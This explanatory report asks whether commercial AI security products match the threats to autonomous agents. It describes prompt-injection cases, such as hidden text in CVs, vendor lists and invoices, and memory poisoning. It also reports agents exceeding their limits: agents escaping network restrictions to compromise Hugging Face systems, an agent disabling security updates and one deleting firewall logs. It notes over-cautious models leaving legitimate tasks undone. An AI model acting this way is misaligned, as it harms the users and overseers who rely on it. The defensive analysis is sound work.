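# Do commercial AI security products match the threats to autonomous agents?

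## What is an autonomous agent, and what does its threat model contain?

An autonomous agent is a language model that software runs in a loop to pursue a goal, choosing actions and using their results. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can edit files, run commands, query databases and send money. *Agentao* (2026), a design for a controlled agent runtime, treats these side effects as the difference between the two. Companies now sell several hundred products for securing agents and the AI systems around them, from filters that screen text to services that issue agents their own credentials. Whether those products match the threats depends on what an agent consists of, where someone can interfere with it, and what can go wrong without interference.

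An agent in a company's accounts-payable department might read emails from suppliers, look up the matching purchase orders, keep notes on each supplier, and pass payments to a second agent, which releases the money. It would act with the permissions of one finance employee.

### The parts of an agent

The model is the part of an agent that produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a function from a context, meaning all the input for one call, to an output. The harness is the software around the model. It builds the context, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and holds the permissions those actions need. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) cites an example from the documentation of Anthropic's coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

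*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the accounts-payable agent would work in much the same way. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the employee's request, such as to process this morning's invoices. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as reading the inbox. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The model's next tool call might be for the purchase order, the supplier's record or a new note. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. The full sequence of inputs, decisions and actions in a task is the agent's trajectory.

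In this design, the model's only input is what the harness sends it, and the context window (the maximum amount of text for one call) limits the length of that input. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Compaction could remove a detail from an early supplier email.

Some tools come with the harness, and others come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Tools in the same harness can therefore have different levels of protection.

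An agent's memory outlasts a single task. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which keeps the current work coherent, from long-term storage. In accounts payable, long-term storage might record that a supplier changed banks in March. Credentials are the keys and tokens that the agent uses to show that it may act in the mail server, the order database and the bank. Here they carry delegated authority, which means the employee has given the agent permission to act on their behalf.

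Some agents also hand work to other agents. Lazer and colleagues describe a coordinating agent that routes subtasks to specialised agents. Agents can also create such sub-agents on their own, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

De Macedo says an agent harness must have a loop, a tool interface, context management, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. Without such a control, de Macedo argues, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports. Much of what security companies sell amounts to an extra control of this kind, which the customer adds from outside.

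### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can give the text to the model directly or leave it where the agent will read it, which is called indirect injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening tool to approve them for interview, and the model obeys. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes a case closer to accounts payable, in which a user asks an agent to check a list of vendors against a database. The list contains a comment, invisible to a human reader and disguised as a compliance change, with instructions to email the vendors' bank details. A susceptible agent sends them, and the user sees only a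 completed checklist.

The weakness comes from how models take in text. The harness can label one passage as the company's instructions and another as the body of an email, and developers train models to give the first more weight. But the model receives both as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments it computes with, and predicts the next token from all of them. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text from a form runs as a database command. Programmers can permanently prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which specify which part is data so that the database engine never executes it. The telephone network once had a similar flaw. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how people could no longer control the network by whistling into a phone once its commands moved to a separate channel from the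 voices.

Nobody has found the equivalent for language models. David C thinks there may never be one, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix this fault in an ordinary program, but David C says that with a language model they can only make the deception less likely and limit what it achieves.

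Newer models resist cruder attacks. Shaw ran 43 attacks on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra with no added defence, and one succeeded. But Shaw wrote those attacks in advance, and warns against treating a low success rate on fixed attacks as robustness. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant that fixed attacks fooled less than 1% of the time. An automated attacker that reworked the apparent context of the request, such as who was asking and on what authority, succeeded 96.7% of the time.

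They also think the usual view of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, is too narrow. An email stating that the department head has approved a refund may contain no suspicious instruction, but the claim may be false. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had never given. Two detectors from Meta separated the versions at close to chance (0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance). This is hardly the detectors' fault, since they saw only the email, and nothing in an email settles whether its claims are true. Refusing to act on any such claim wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also block the refunds that the department head did approve.

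### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, builds one from assets, adversaries, weak spots, the points where untrusted data enters, and assumptions about the system's dependencies. A threat model for an agent likewise has five parts: assets, adversaries, entry points, paths to harm, and assumptions.

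Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting a threat model from assets because this forces a company to decide what the system must never do. In accounts payable, the assets include money, suppliers' bank details, the mailbox, the credentials and the agent's notes. The notes matter because a false entry can redirect payments weeks later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses an attack of this type on ChatGPT's app for Mac computers. A malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory, which made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

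The adversary may be a stranger who can send an email, a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox, or an employee who lacks payment rights. None of them needs access to the model. Their entry points are the places where their text can reach the context: messages, attachments, free-text fields in an order, descriptions of outside tools, and stored notes. *SoK* (2026), a study of the attack surface of agents, argues that emails, web pages and uploaded documents must be treated as hostile when they enter the context. A path to harm connects an entry point to an asset. For example, text from an invoice could enter the context, be saved in a note, reach the second agent in a message, and lead to a bank transfer.

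Published threat models make very different assumptions, which determine what a test result means. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, assumes that nobody has tampered with the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes nothing about the model's behaviour and relies on the operating system, the sandbox and a monitor that checks each action. Shaw assumes one agent and a trusted user, and excludes attacks between agents and attacks through memory that persists between sessions. A perfect score in Shaw's setting would therefore not show how well a defence handles attacks through the accounts-payable agent's notes or its messages to the second agent.

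### Harm without an attacker, and harm from permitted steps

A conventional threat model identifies an adversary, but an agent can cause harm without one. The US standards institute NIST, in a request for information on agent security, lists three sources of risk: hostile data, insecure models, and models that take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a real incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards off, got around their network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were pursuing their evaluation tasks, and no outside attacker directed them.

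An agent can also cause harm without taking a forbidden step. *Agent libOS* (2026), another runtime design, warns of actions that look plausible individually but are dangerous in combination. Looking up a supplier's bank details is routine, and so is emailing a supplier, but an agent that looks up the details and then emails them to the wrong recipient has leaked them. Sometimes a single permitted action is enough. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a patch-installing agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions cover both tasks.

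Whether an action is allowed can even depend on a fact that isn't in the request. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) has 375 test cases set in simulated company systems, in pairs that share a business goal but differ in what the records permit. In one pair, an accounts-payable supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice on file lowers it to 50,000. The agent should refuse in the version where the notice is already in force and approve in the version where it takes effect later.

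Across 12 current models, the agents avoided prohibited actions in 88.0% of the runs that tested for them, and handled both versions of a pair correctly 79.1% of the time. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra avoided harm in 99.1% of runs, but its caution left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks incomplete. In a follow-up with six models, Zhao and Lin removed the deciding record. Agents then went ahead with the action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the records plainly withheld permission, although four privacy tasks account for most of that gap. The simulated companies had no enforcement check to block the prohibited action, so the figures measure the models' judgement, not the losses that a firm with working payment controls would suffer.

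### Four failures in accounts payable

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company following this advice would not deploy the accounts-payable agent. If it does, the agent can fail in at least four ways.

1. A malicious email. An invoice arrives with hidden text that makes the agent replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents while they run, describes this fraud and points out that employees cannot guarantee a check of every invoice at scale. The order is real and the amount is right. Only the account is wrong.

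2. A mistaken mass action. The employee asks the agent to clear all overdue invoices before the month closes. The agent counts 300 disputed invoices as overdue and pays them too. It might also arrive there by degrees, reading the task a little more loosely at each step of a long trajectory; researchers call such a gradual departure goal drift.

3. Misuse of valid permission. A colleague with no payment rights asks the agent to release a payment, and it does so with the rights of the employee it works for. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent in a similar position. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains the power to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

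4. A bad message to the second agent. The first agent, misled or simply wrong, reports that a manager has approved a transfer. The second agent has seen neither the email nor the order, and pays on the strength of the message. *AGATE* (2026), a runtime defence for agents, refuses to treat messages from other agents as a source of authorisation. Without some such rule, an attacker who controls the first agent in effect controls the second.

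A product meant to address any of these threats should be evaluated on whether it can observe the harmful step, correctly identify it as harmful, stop it in time, and undo it.

Where a security product is installed determines what it can inspect. A filter on incoming mail can inspect an invoice but not the resulting transfer, while a gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tools, can inspect the transfer but may not have access to the invoice. Judging whether the transfer is legitimate also requires other facts, such as the supplier's previous account number or the payment limit in force that day, and customers will soon turn off a product that blocks too many legitimate payments. The product must block a bad transfer before the tool runs, because an alert sent afterwards can't prevent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action as a security violation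 if a monitor blocks it before execution.

Recovering from the attack involves more than reversing the payment. Even if the bank returns the money sent because of the malicious email, the false account number may still be in the agent's notes, where the agent will look when the supplier's next invoice arrives.

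## What products are sold to secure AI agents?

Companies sell products that read an agent's inputs, check its tool calls, manage its credentials, look for weaknesses before it goes live, or supervise it while it works. Most fall into seven categories, though a product often spans several.

- Guardrails screen the text that enters or leaves a model or agent, and block what looks like an attack or a leak. Vendors call them prompt firewalls when they run as a separate service in front of the model.
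- Gateways check each request that passes between an agent and its tools or models.
- Agent identity products give agents their own credentials and limit what those credentials allow.
- Posture management products inventory a company's AI systems and flag risky settings, permissions and connections.
- Red-team platforms attack an AI system automatically to find its weaknesses.
- Observability and governance products find the agents running in a company, record what they do and apply company policy to them.
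- Guardian agents are AI systems that supervise other agents and block risky actions. The name comes from the analyst firm Gartner.

For the accounts-payable agent, a guardrail could scan the supplier's email, a gateway could check the payment request, and an identity product could block the agent's access to the bank account. A posture tool might have flagged months earlier that the agent could both read email from strangers and send money.

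Several organisations have mapped this market. They count different things, and all of them rely heavily on what vendors publish about themselves.

### Where products cluster

In *The AI Defense Matrix*, Zeltser and Yu divide the market with a grid. The eight rows are kinds of AI asset that need their own defences: the platforms that models run on, the tools that orchestrate agents, AI-generated code, gateways and routers, models, training data, runtime data, and agent identities. The six columns are the security functions in a NIST framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each of the 48 cells pairs an asset with a function. The cell for protecting agent identities, for example, contains short-lived credentials and limits on what an agent may do.

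They also keep a catalogue that places each product in the cells it covers. Zeltser reports that it lists 239 products. Each placement is a coverage claim, which is a statement that a product addresses an asset or threat, whether or not anyone has tested the claim. All but 16 products cover more than one cell, so there are far more claims than products.

Runtime data has the most claims, at 244. It includes prompts, documents the model retrieves, and the agent's memory. Orchestration tools, which include harnesses and their plugins, have 212, agent identities have 142, and models have 116. By function, 312 claims are for protecting an asset, 302 for detecting attacks on it, and 202 for identifying what a company has and where the risks are. Almost half of the products claim to protect runtime data. More than a quarter of the combinations of asset and function have no products, and only a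 handful of products help with response or recovery.

Zeltser explains part of this pattern with an argument that Yu first made about security products in general. Technology can do much to identify and protect assets, but responding to incidents and recovering from them depend more on people. The pattern also reflects what established companies already sold. Code-scanning companies extended their scanners to AI-generated code, and data-security and cloud-security companies extended their products to training data and AI platforms. No existing type of security company clearly covered prompts, harnesses, models and agent identities, and startups now compete with large firms such as Palo Alto Networks and Okta to protect them.

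The crowded cell groups different kinds of protection together. In accounts payable, the supplier's email and the agent's notes on the supplier are both runtime data. A product that screens incoming email could therefore earn the same coverage claim as one that detects a false bank account in the notes, although they would stop the fraud at very different points. In a companion guide for buyers, Zeltser adds that about a third of all claims in the catalogue are secondary or adjacent, meaning that the vendor built the product mainly for something else.

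The catalogue has stricter entry rules than most maps. Zeltser explains that it lists only products on general sale or in public preview. It leaves out products that use AI to protect ordinary networks, which some vendors also market as "AI security". Zeltser says the maintainers use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources. These checks can establish that a vendor has documented a feature, but not how often the feature stops an attack, which is information that public sources seldom contain.

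The rows are also still changing. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser said that he and Yu were not certain they had grouped the eight assets correctly. They have since renamed two rows. In the current version, which Zeltser describes in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, "gateways and routers" has become "AI traffic", and the orchestration row now includes coding tools. Software that connects an agent to an MCP server belongs to orchestration, while a gateway that enforces rules on that connection belongs to traffic. A product that does both needs a claim in both rows, and moving the boundary between them would change the totals even if the products stayed the same.

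### A directory of 457 companies

Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025) counts companies instead of products. On 14 October 2026, this continually updated directory listed 457 vendors in 14 categories. Vendors appear in an average of 2.7 categories each, so the counts below add up to 1,223.

| Category | Vendors | What the products do |
|---|---|---|
| Observability and governance | 298 | Find agents, record their behaviour and apply policy |
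| Runtime and guardrails | 233 | Inspect content and actions as the agent runs, and block attacks |
| AI identity | 118 | Issue credentials to agents and limit them |
| MCP and model gateways | 109 | Check requests between agents and their tools or models |
| AI red teaming | 94 | Attack AI systems to find weaknesses |
| AI data governance | 76 | Control which data agents can read, write and reveal |
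| AI posture management | 74 | Map agents and models, and flag risky settings |
| Model security | 57 | Scan model files for backdoors and tampering |
| AI endpoint security | 43 | Monitor and stop agents on employees' computers |
| AI browser security | 34 | Control the use of AI tools in the browser |
| AI network security | 25 | Inspect AI traffic on the company network |
| Sandboxing | 25 | Isolate the code and actions that agents run |
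| AI code security | 23 | Check AI-generated code and govern coding agents |
| Security for AI in online applications | 14 | Govern agents inside business software such as Copilot Studio |

About half of the directory's vendors (51%) sell runtime protection or guardrails, and similarly, almost half of the catalogue's products protect runtime data. The directory's largest category, observability and governance, has no exact counterpart in the catalogue because it combines finding agents, watching them and setting rules for them.

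Only 25 vendors offer sandboxing, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the sandbox among the few components that a defence should rely on. More agents run in a sandbox than this number suggests, because harnesses such as Codex include their own. Still, independent companies appear to see more business in inspecting agents than in isolating them.

The directory's growth is a poor guide to the market's growth. Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology* gives a total of 294 vendors for 8 June, so the list grew by 163 in about four months. But the number of listed companies founded between 2023 and 2025 rose by 85 over the same period. About half of the increase therefore came from companies that already existed in June but had not yet been listed or did not yet qualify. Some 143 of the 457 companies now listed are older security vendors that have repositioned themselves.

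Prompt Security sells guardrails and red teaming, so it competes with many of the companies in its list. It compiles the list from vendors' websites, product documents, funding announcements and analysts' coverage, and sorts the companies by their publicly stated capabilities. It tells readers to verify the details with the vendor.

Some individual entries show the limits of these counts. Prompt Security puts Mint Security in the runtime category although, according to its entry, Mint has not publicly disclosed how its product observes an agent. AariaSec, which Prompt Security describes as having three pilot customers and no revenue, counts as much toward the runtime total as ActiveFence, which has raised $140 million. The same file lists a company called A Security under AI red teaming, but its entry describes AI agents that look for exploitable weaknesses across a customer's environment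 and doesn't mention AI systems as the target. Zeltser's rule about naming the protected asset would probably exclude it.

### The maps from OWASP and Gartner

In spring 2026, OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released separate guides to security products for applications that use language models, for agents, and for red teaming. The guide for agents, *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026), groups products by the stage of development at which a company would use them and by the threats they address.

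OWASP's online directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, lists 145 entries for generative AI applications, 84 for agents and 39 for red teaming. Testing and evaluation is the most common stage, with 110 entries, followed by monitoring with 93 and operation with 85. Testing looks more prominent here than in Prompt Security's directory, where about one vendor in five does red teaming. The two directories don't really conflict, because OWASP's testing stage includes any product that is useful during testing, and one product can appear at several stages.

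The generative AI and agentic product categories overlap. For example, the access-management company Veza has a product listed under generative AI that shows which people, machines and AI agents can reach a company's models and training data. A buyer looking only at the agentic entries would miss it.

Scott Clinton, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs, itself a security vendor, that the guide is free of vendor bias and that its latest revision draws on solutions submitted to the project. Relying on submissions favours companies that want to be listed. Many of these companies also sponsor the project. In March, OWASP (2026) named eight new sponsors, including F5, NeuralTrust and Straiker, which all sell AI security products. None of this makes an entry false, and OWASP states that the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement.

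The agentic landscape matches products to threats, including those on OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks to agents. Straiker uses its listing to claim broad coverage. In April, its chief architect wrote in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift* (Modalavalasa, 2026) that the company appears in all three landscapes because it designed its products around the whole life of an agent. Straiker's Discover AI makes an inventory of agents and their tools, Ascend AI repeatedly attacks the agents, and Defend AI applies guardrails while they run.

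Modalavalasa, who also contributes to the OWASP project, argues convincingly that agents need more than input and output filters. A tool can change its behaviour after a company has approved it, and a bad instruction can spread from one agent to the next. The article also lists leaks through memory that persists between sessions, and gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. Continual testing is a plausible answer to tools that change, but the article doesn't explain how any of Straiker's products would limit what an agent remembers, and it reports no test results. Appearing in three landscapes is evidence that Straiker has a broad product line, but a customer would still need to find out how well each part works.

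Gartner uses a single category, AI application security, for much of what Prompt Security splits into red teaming, posture management and guardrails. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* defines the category as technology that combines security testing, exposure management and runtime defence to protect the AI applications and agents a company develops.

The page lists a strange mixture of 22 products. It includes dedicated tools such as Cisco AI Defense, but also a general networking service from Cato Networks and a log-management system from Coralogix. The entry for Cytex describes software for automated cryptocurrency trading. The entry for Pillar Security describes wallets and keys for blockchain applications, although Gartner elsewhere includes Pillar among its specialists in agent security. Only one of the first 20 products had a user rating, from a single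 reviewer.

Other analysts use different names for these products. KuppingerCole's analyst report *Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025) reviews products that safeguard AI applications in development and production, a category that overlaps with Gartner's. A familiar label can also cover very different services. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers can't tell whether a red-team vendor tests how a real system behaves or just runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to make a model break its rules).

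Spending figures have the same problem with boundaries. Gartner (2026) puts the market for securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and forecasts almost $4.8 billion in 2027. It names four segments:

- AI application security ($508 million in 2026)
- AI usage control ($433 million)
- AI governance platforms ($275 million)
- AI gateways ($251 million)

Another $1.37 billion, or 48% of the total, falls under "other", which Gartner doesn't break down in its announcement. Agent identity, posture management and guardian agents don't have segments of their own. The figures are good evidence that companies are spending quickly, but they give little indication of how much goes to protecting agents that act rather than controlling what employees type into chatbots.

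### Acquisitions and the case for platforms

Large security companies are buying many of the startups on these maps. A later version of Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map*, with 466 companies, lists 37 acquisitions: four in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 20 so far in 2026. Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco have made three each. SentinelOne now owns Prompt Security, so the map belongs to one of the companies consolidating the market. OWASP's announcement also lists Zscaler's purchase of SPLX, CrowdStrike's of Pangea, F5's of CalypsoAI and Check Point's of Lakera.

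By Zeltser's count, larger companies have already bought more than one in ten of the catalogue's products. He cites a funding analysis by Mike Privette in which AI security, including products that use AI for other security work, accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals over three years but only 3% of the money. Privette interprets this as a sign that existing vendors are absorbing the field before many independent companies can grow large in it. Something similar happened in cloud security.

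Gartner also expects more acquisitions. It says large vendors are likely to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, which often build on systems those vendors already sell, but many startups are still entering application security and usage control.

The vendors' case for combining products is reasonable. In the invoice fraud, a guardrail and a gateway each receive only part of the evidence. A platform that combined that evidence could compare the transfer with the invoice, the supplier's record and the employee's request.

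Some vendors already describe their products this way. According to Palo Alto Networks' entry on Gartner Peer Insights, its Prisma AIRS platform governs an agent's identity and actions, and stops misuse even when the agent has valid access. According to Proofpoint's entry, its product checks whether an agent's actions match the user's intent through the entire chain of execution. Proofpoint bought the startup Acuvity in February 2026, and Prompt Security's entry for Acuvity attributes the deal to the startup's intent-based controls.

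If these products work as described, they close some of the gaps between categories. But buying a company doesn't connect its software to the rest of a platform, and a guardrail and a gateway under one brand may still make their decisions separately. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which capability a product began with, which ones the vendor added later, and what happens to their data and contract if another company buys the vendor. Prompt Security ranks vendors by the number of categories they claim, and says the ranking measures coverage, not quality.

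### Guardian agents

Guardian agents are the most ambitious version of the platform argument, because they would supervise all the agents in a company, whichever vendors supplied them. Gartner (2025) promoted the idea in June 2025 and described three uses. Reviewers would check AI-generated content, monitors would track what agents do so that a person or another AI system could follow up, and protectors would adjust or block actions automatically.

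Gartner's first Market Guide for guardian agents, published in February 2026, has stricter requirements. The Hacker News (2026) lists the guide's three areas of mandatory features: visibility into what each agent does, continuous assurance that agents remain secure and compliant, and runtime inspection and enforcement. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a third party's notes on the guide, interprets this to mean that a product that only monitors agents, or only manages their security posture, does not qualify. On that reading, many of the 298 vendors in Prompt Security's largest category would need to add enforcement before their products qualified as guardian agents.

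The main argument for a separate supervisory product is that a cloud provider can monitor agents inside its own cloud, but not when they call a tool or hand work to an agent somewhere else. Gartner therefore recommends a neutral layer that the customer controls. According to the third party's notes, Gartner predicts that by 2029, in more than 70% of organisations, independent guardian agents will remove the need for about half of the existing security systems that protect agent activity.

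The article in The Hacker News comes from Orchid Security, an identity company that appears in the guide, and it is frank about how hard this will be. Gartner describes six ways to deliver a guardian agent, and Orchid finds a weakness in each:

- Standalone platforms that collect logs tend to observe more than they intervene.
- Gateways work only on the traffic that passes through them, and teams can bypass them.
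- Modules inside an agent platform can act quickly, but usually govern only that platform.
- Add-ons to an orchestration system help only if the company runs its agents through that system.
- Splitting the work between employees' computers and the cloud avoids a single choke point, but is harder to build well.
- Shared standards and interfaces could connect the other five, but are still immature.

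Orchid has a commercial interest in making rival designs look incomplete, but these limits are hard to dispute because they follow from where each product sits. A gateway, for example, can block only requests that pass through it.

The Market Guide describes guardian agent deployments as mainly prototypes or pilots, though some advanced organisations already use early versions. Gartner also seems to have lowered its forecast. In June 2025 it predicted that guardian agents would account for at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. The notes on the February 2026 guide give at least 6%, or more than $3 billion a year. Gartner may have changed how it measures the wider market, so the two figures might not be directly comparable.

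Vendors often quote another forecast from the Market Guide in their marketing. Gartner predicts that, through 2028, at least 80% of unauthorised transactions by AI agents will come from internal violations of company policy, such as sharing too much information, unacceptable use or misguided behaviour by the AI, rather than from malicious attacks. DTEX (2026), which sells software for detecting insider risk, quotes this as a reason to monitor behaviour. Silverfort, an identity-security company, also quotes it on its page *Gartner® Report*.

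The figure is a prediction, and nobody has measured the share. It also counts transactions rather than losses, so one successful fraud could cost more than a hundred cases of oversharing. But it fits the accounts-payable example, where two of the four failures needed no outside attacker, and it matters because half the vendors in this market sell runtime protection. A guardrail that redacts sensitive data could catch some oversharing. It would be less likely to stop an agent that misreads its instructions and pays 300 disputed invoices, because each payment request looks normal.

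## What attacks and failures of agents have been documented?

Researchers have described several hundred ways to attack an agent. There are far fewer documented cases of agents doing real damage, and in one catalogue of incidents from 2025 and 2026, most of the cases with actual harm involved no attacker. The attack research and the incident records each omit much of what the other covers.

### The OWASP list of agent risks

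In December 2025 OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of ten kinds of risk. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, wrote a working definition of each entry so that they could sort incidents by it. In plain words, the entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker's text redirects what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the permissions it has.
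3. Identity and privilege abuse: someone exploits credentials, delegated authority or inherited permissions.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, MCP server, software package or model is hostile, or someone has tampered with it.
5. Unexpected code execution: code or commands run where none should be able to.
6. Memory and context poisoning: corrupted stored content affects the agent's later work.
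7. Insecure inter-agent communication: someone forges, alters or intercepts a message between agents.
8. Cascading failures: a fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step.
10. Rogue agents: an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended limits.

The accounts-payable failures fit several entries on the list. The invoice with hidden text is a goal hijack, the payment of 300 disputed invoices is tool misuse, and the colleague's use of the agent's payment rights is privilege abuse. A false approval sent to the second agent is insecure communication if an attacker forged it, and a cascading failure if the first agent was wrong. Among real events, 350 of the 451 records to which Kumar and colleagues could apply the list also needed more than one entry.

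Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, that early adopters have already experienced the listed risks. Their example of a goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the message. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer, so they record EchoLeak as a demonstration. The post names no incident for four of the entries (identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures and trust exploitation). The list reflects the judgement of hundreds of contributors, including vendors, about what can go wrong, and doesn't indicate how often each failure occurs.

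### Attacks in the research literature

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews malicious attacks on agents published up to July 2026. It draws on 98 of the 186 sources screened, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports. It lists 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, and sorts the attacks into eight classes by the mechanism that makes them work. One source can appear in several rows of the table.

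| Class | Attacks | Sources | How the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | 21 | Misleading tool descriptions, or tools that change after approval |
| Prompt injection | 57 | 38 | Text that the agent mistakes for instructions |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 | Malicious packages, or malicious "skills" (reusable instruction files for agents) |
| Memory and retrieval | 34 | 21 | False content in notes or in the documents an agent searches |
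| Computer use and coding | 24 | 10 | Abuse of the agent's browser or command line |
| Backdoors | 19 | 14 | Hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off |
| Multi-agent | 18 | 12 | Malicious messages that spread between agents |
| Goals and planning | 11 | 4 | Valid-looking steps that add up to a harmful result |

Truong-Le and colleagues count two attacks separately only if they work differently, for example if the attacker needs different access or different conditions trigger the harm. A hidden instruction counts once, whether it appears in a web page, an email or a document. The totals measure the variety of attacks, not how often anyone uses them. Prompt injection appears in the most sources, but attacks on tools come in more forms.

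Deciding where one attack ends and another begins took a lot of judgement. Two coders working independently recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. Where both had classified the same attack, they chose the same class 79% of the time. They agreed only 41% of the time on where in the system a safeguard takes effect. The team settled the differences by going back to the sources. Another team could easily have reached a count quite different from 284, though it would probably still have found that attacks reach well beyond prompts.

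Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 take effect only when the agent recalls the planted content, often much later. For example, an email could plant a false bank account number in the agent's notes, and a filter on incoming email could catch it only when the email arrives.

The review by Truong-Le and colleagues includes 660 pairs, each linking an attack to a safeguard that a source connects with it. In 382 of the pairs (58%), nobody had evaluated the safeguard against that attack. The reviewers rated protection in the other 278 as strong in 32 cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139. A strong rating means the safeguard dealt with the core of the attack and little of the attack still succeeded under the test conditions. A limited rating means the protection was weak, indirect or easy to break. For instance, in the AgentPoison attack, the attacker plants text in the documents an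 agent searches. Researchers tried filtering out unnatural-looking text and rewording the agent's searches, and the reviewers rated both safeguards as limited.

The ratings may make safeguards look worse than they are. Researchers who introduce an attack have good reason to test it against defences it can beat, and those tests count among the 278. Most of the safeguards come from research papers, system designs and policy proposals, so the ratings don't measure what commercial products achieve. The 382 untested pairs are more worrying, because they include defences that people already recommend.

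Truong-Le and colleagues included only malicious attacks in their review and excluded ordinary model errors, so an agent that paid 300 disputed invoices by mistake would not appear in it.

### Incidents with and without an attacker

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used a system they call ROGUE-AI to catalogue incidents involving AI agents, then re-created many of the incidents to test what had caused them. AI agents ran six rounds of web searches and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other AI agents checked each report against the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated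 and concluded that human error was the cause.

Wang and colleagues kept the 199 verified incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They excluded faults in a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which the agent's owner meant to do harm.

| Type of evidence | Incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 62 | 2 |
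| Researchers' demonstrations on real products | 89 | 1 | 76 |
| Vendors' evaluations and threat reports | 38 | 27 | 4 |

Language models assigned most of these labels, so some may be wrong. A person checked the labels on 30 random incidents and agreed with all of them. Another model relabelled the 72 harmful cases without seeing the original labels, and agreed in 66 of them on whether there was an attacker. Even if the second model was right about the other six, at least 56 of the 72 would still have no attacker.

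Data loss was the most common harm in real-world incidents, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and escapes from a restricted environment, with 10 each. In 23 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or recipient. For example, Claude Code ran a command that removed DataTalks.Club's production systems. In another 21, the agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have required someone to confirm or limit. The agents were mostly doing what their users had asked but failed to notice an ordinary hazard.

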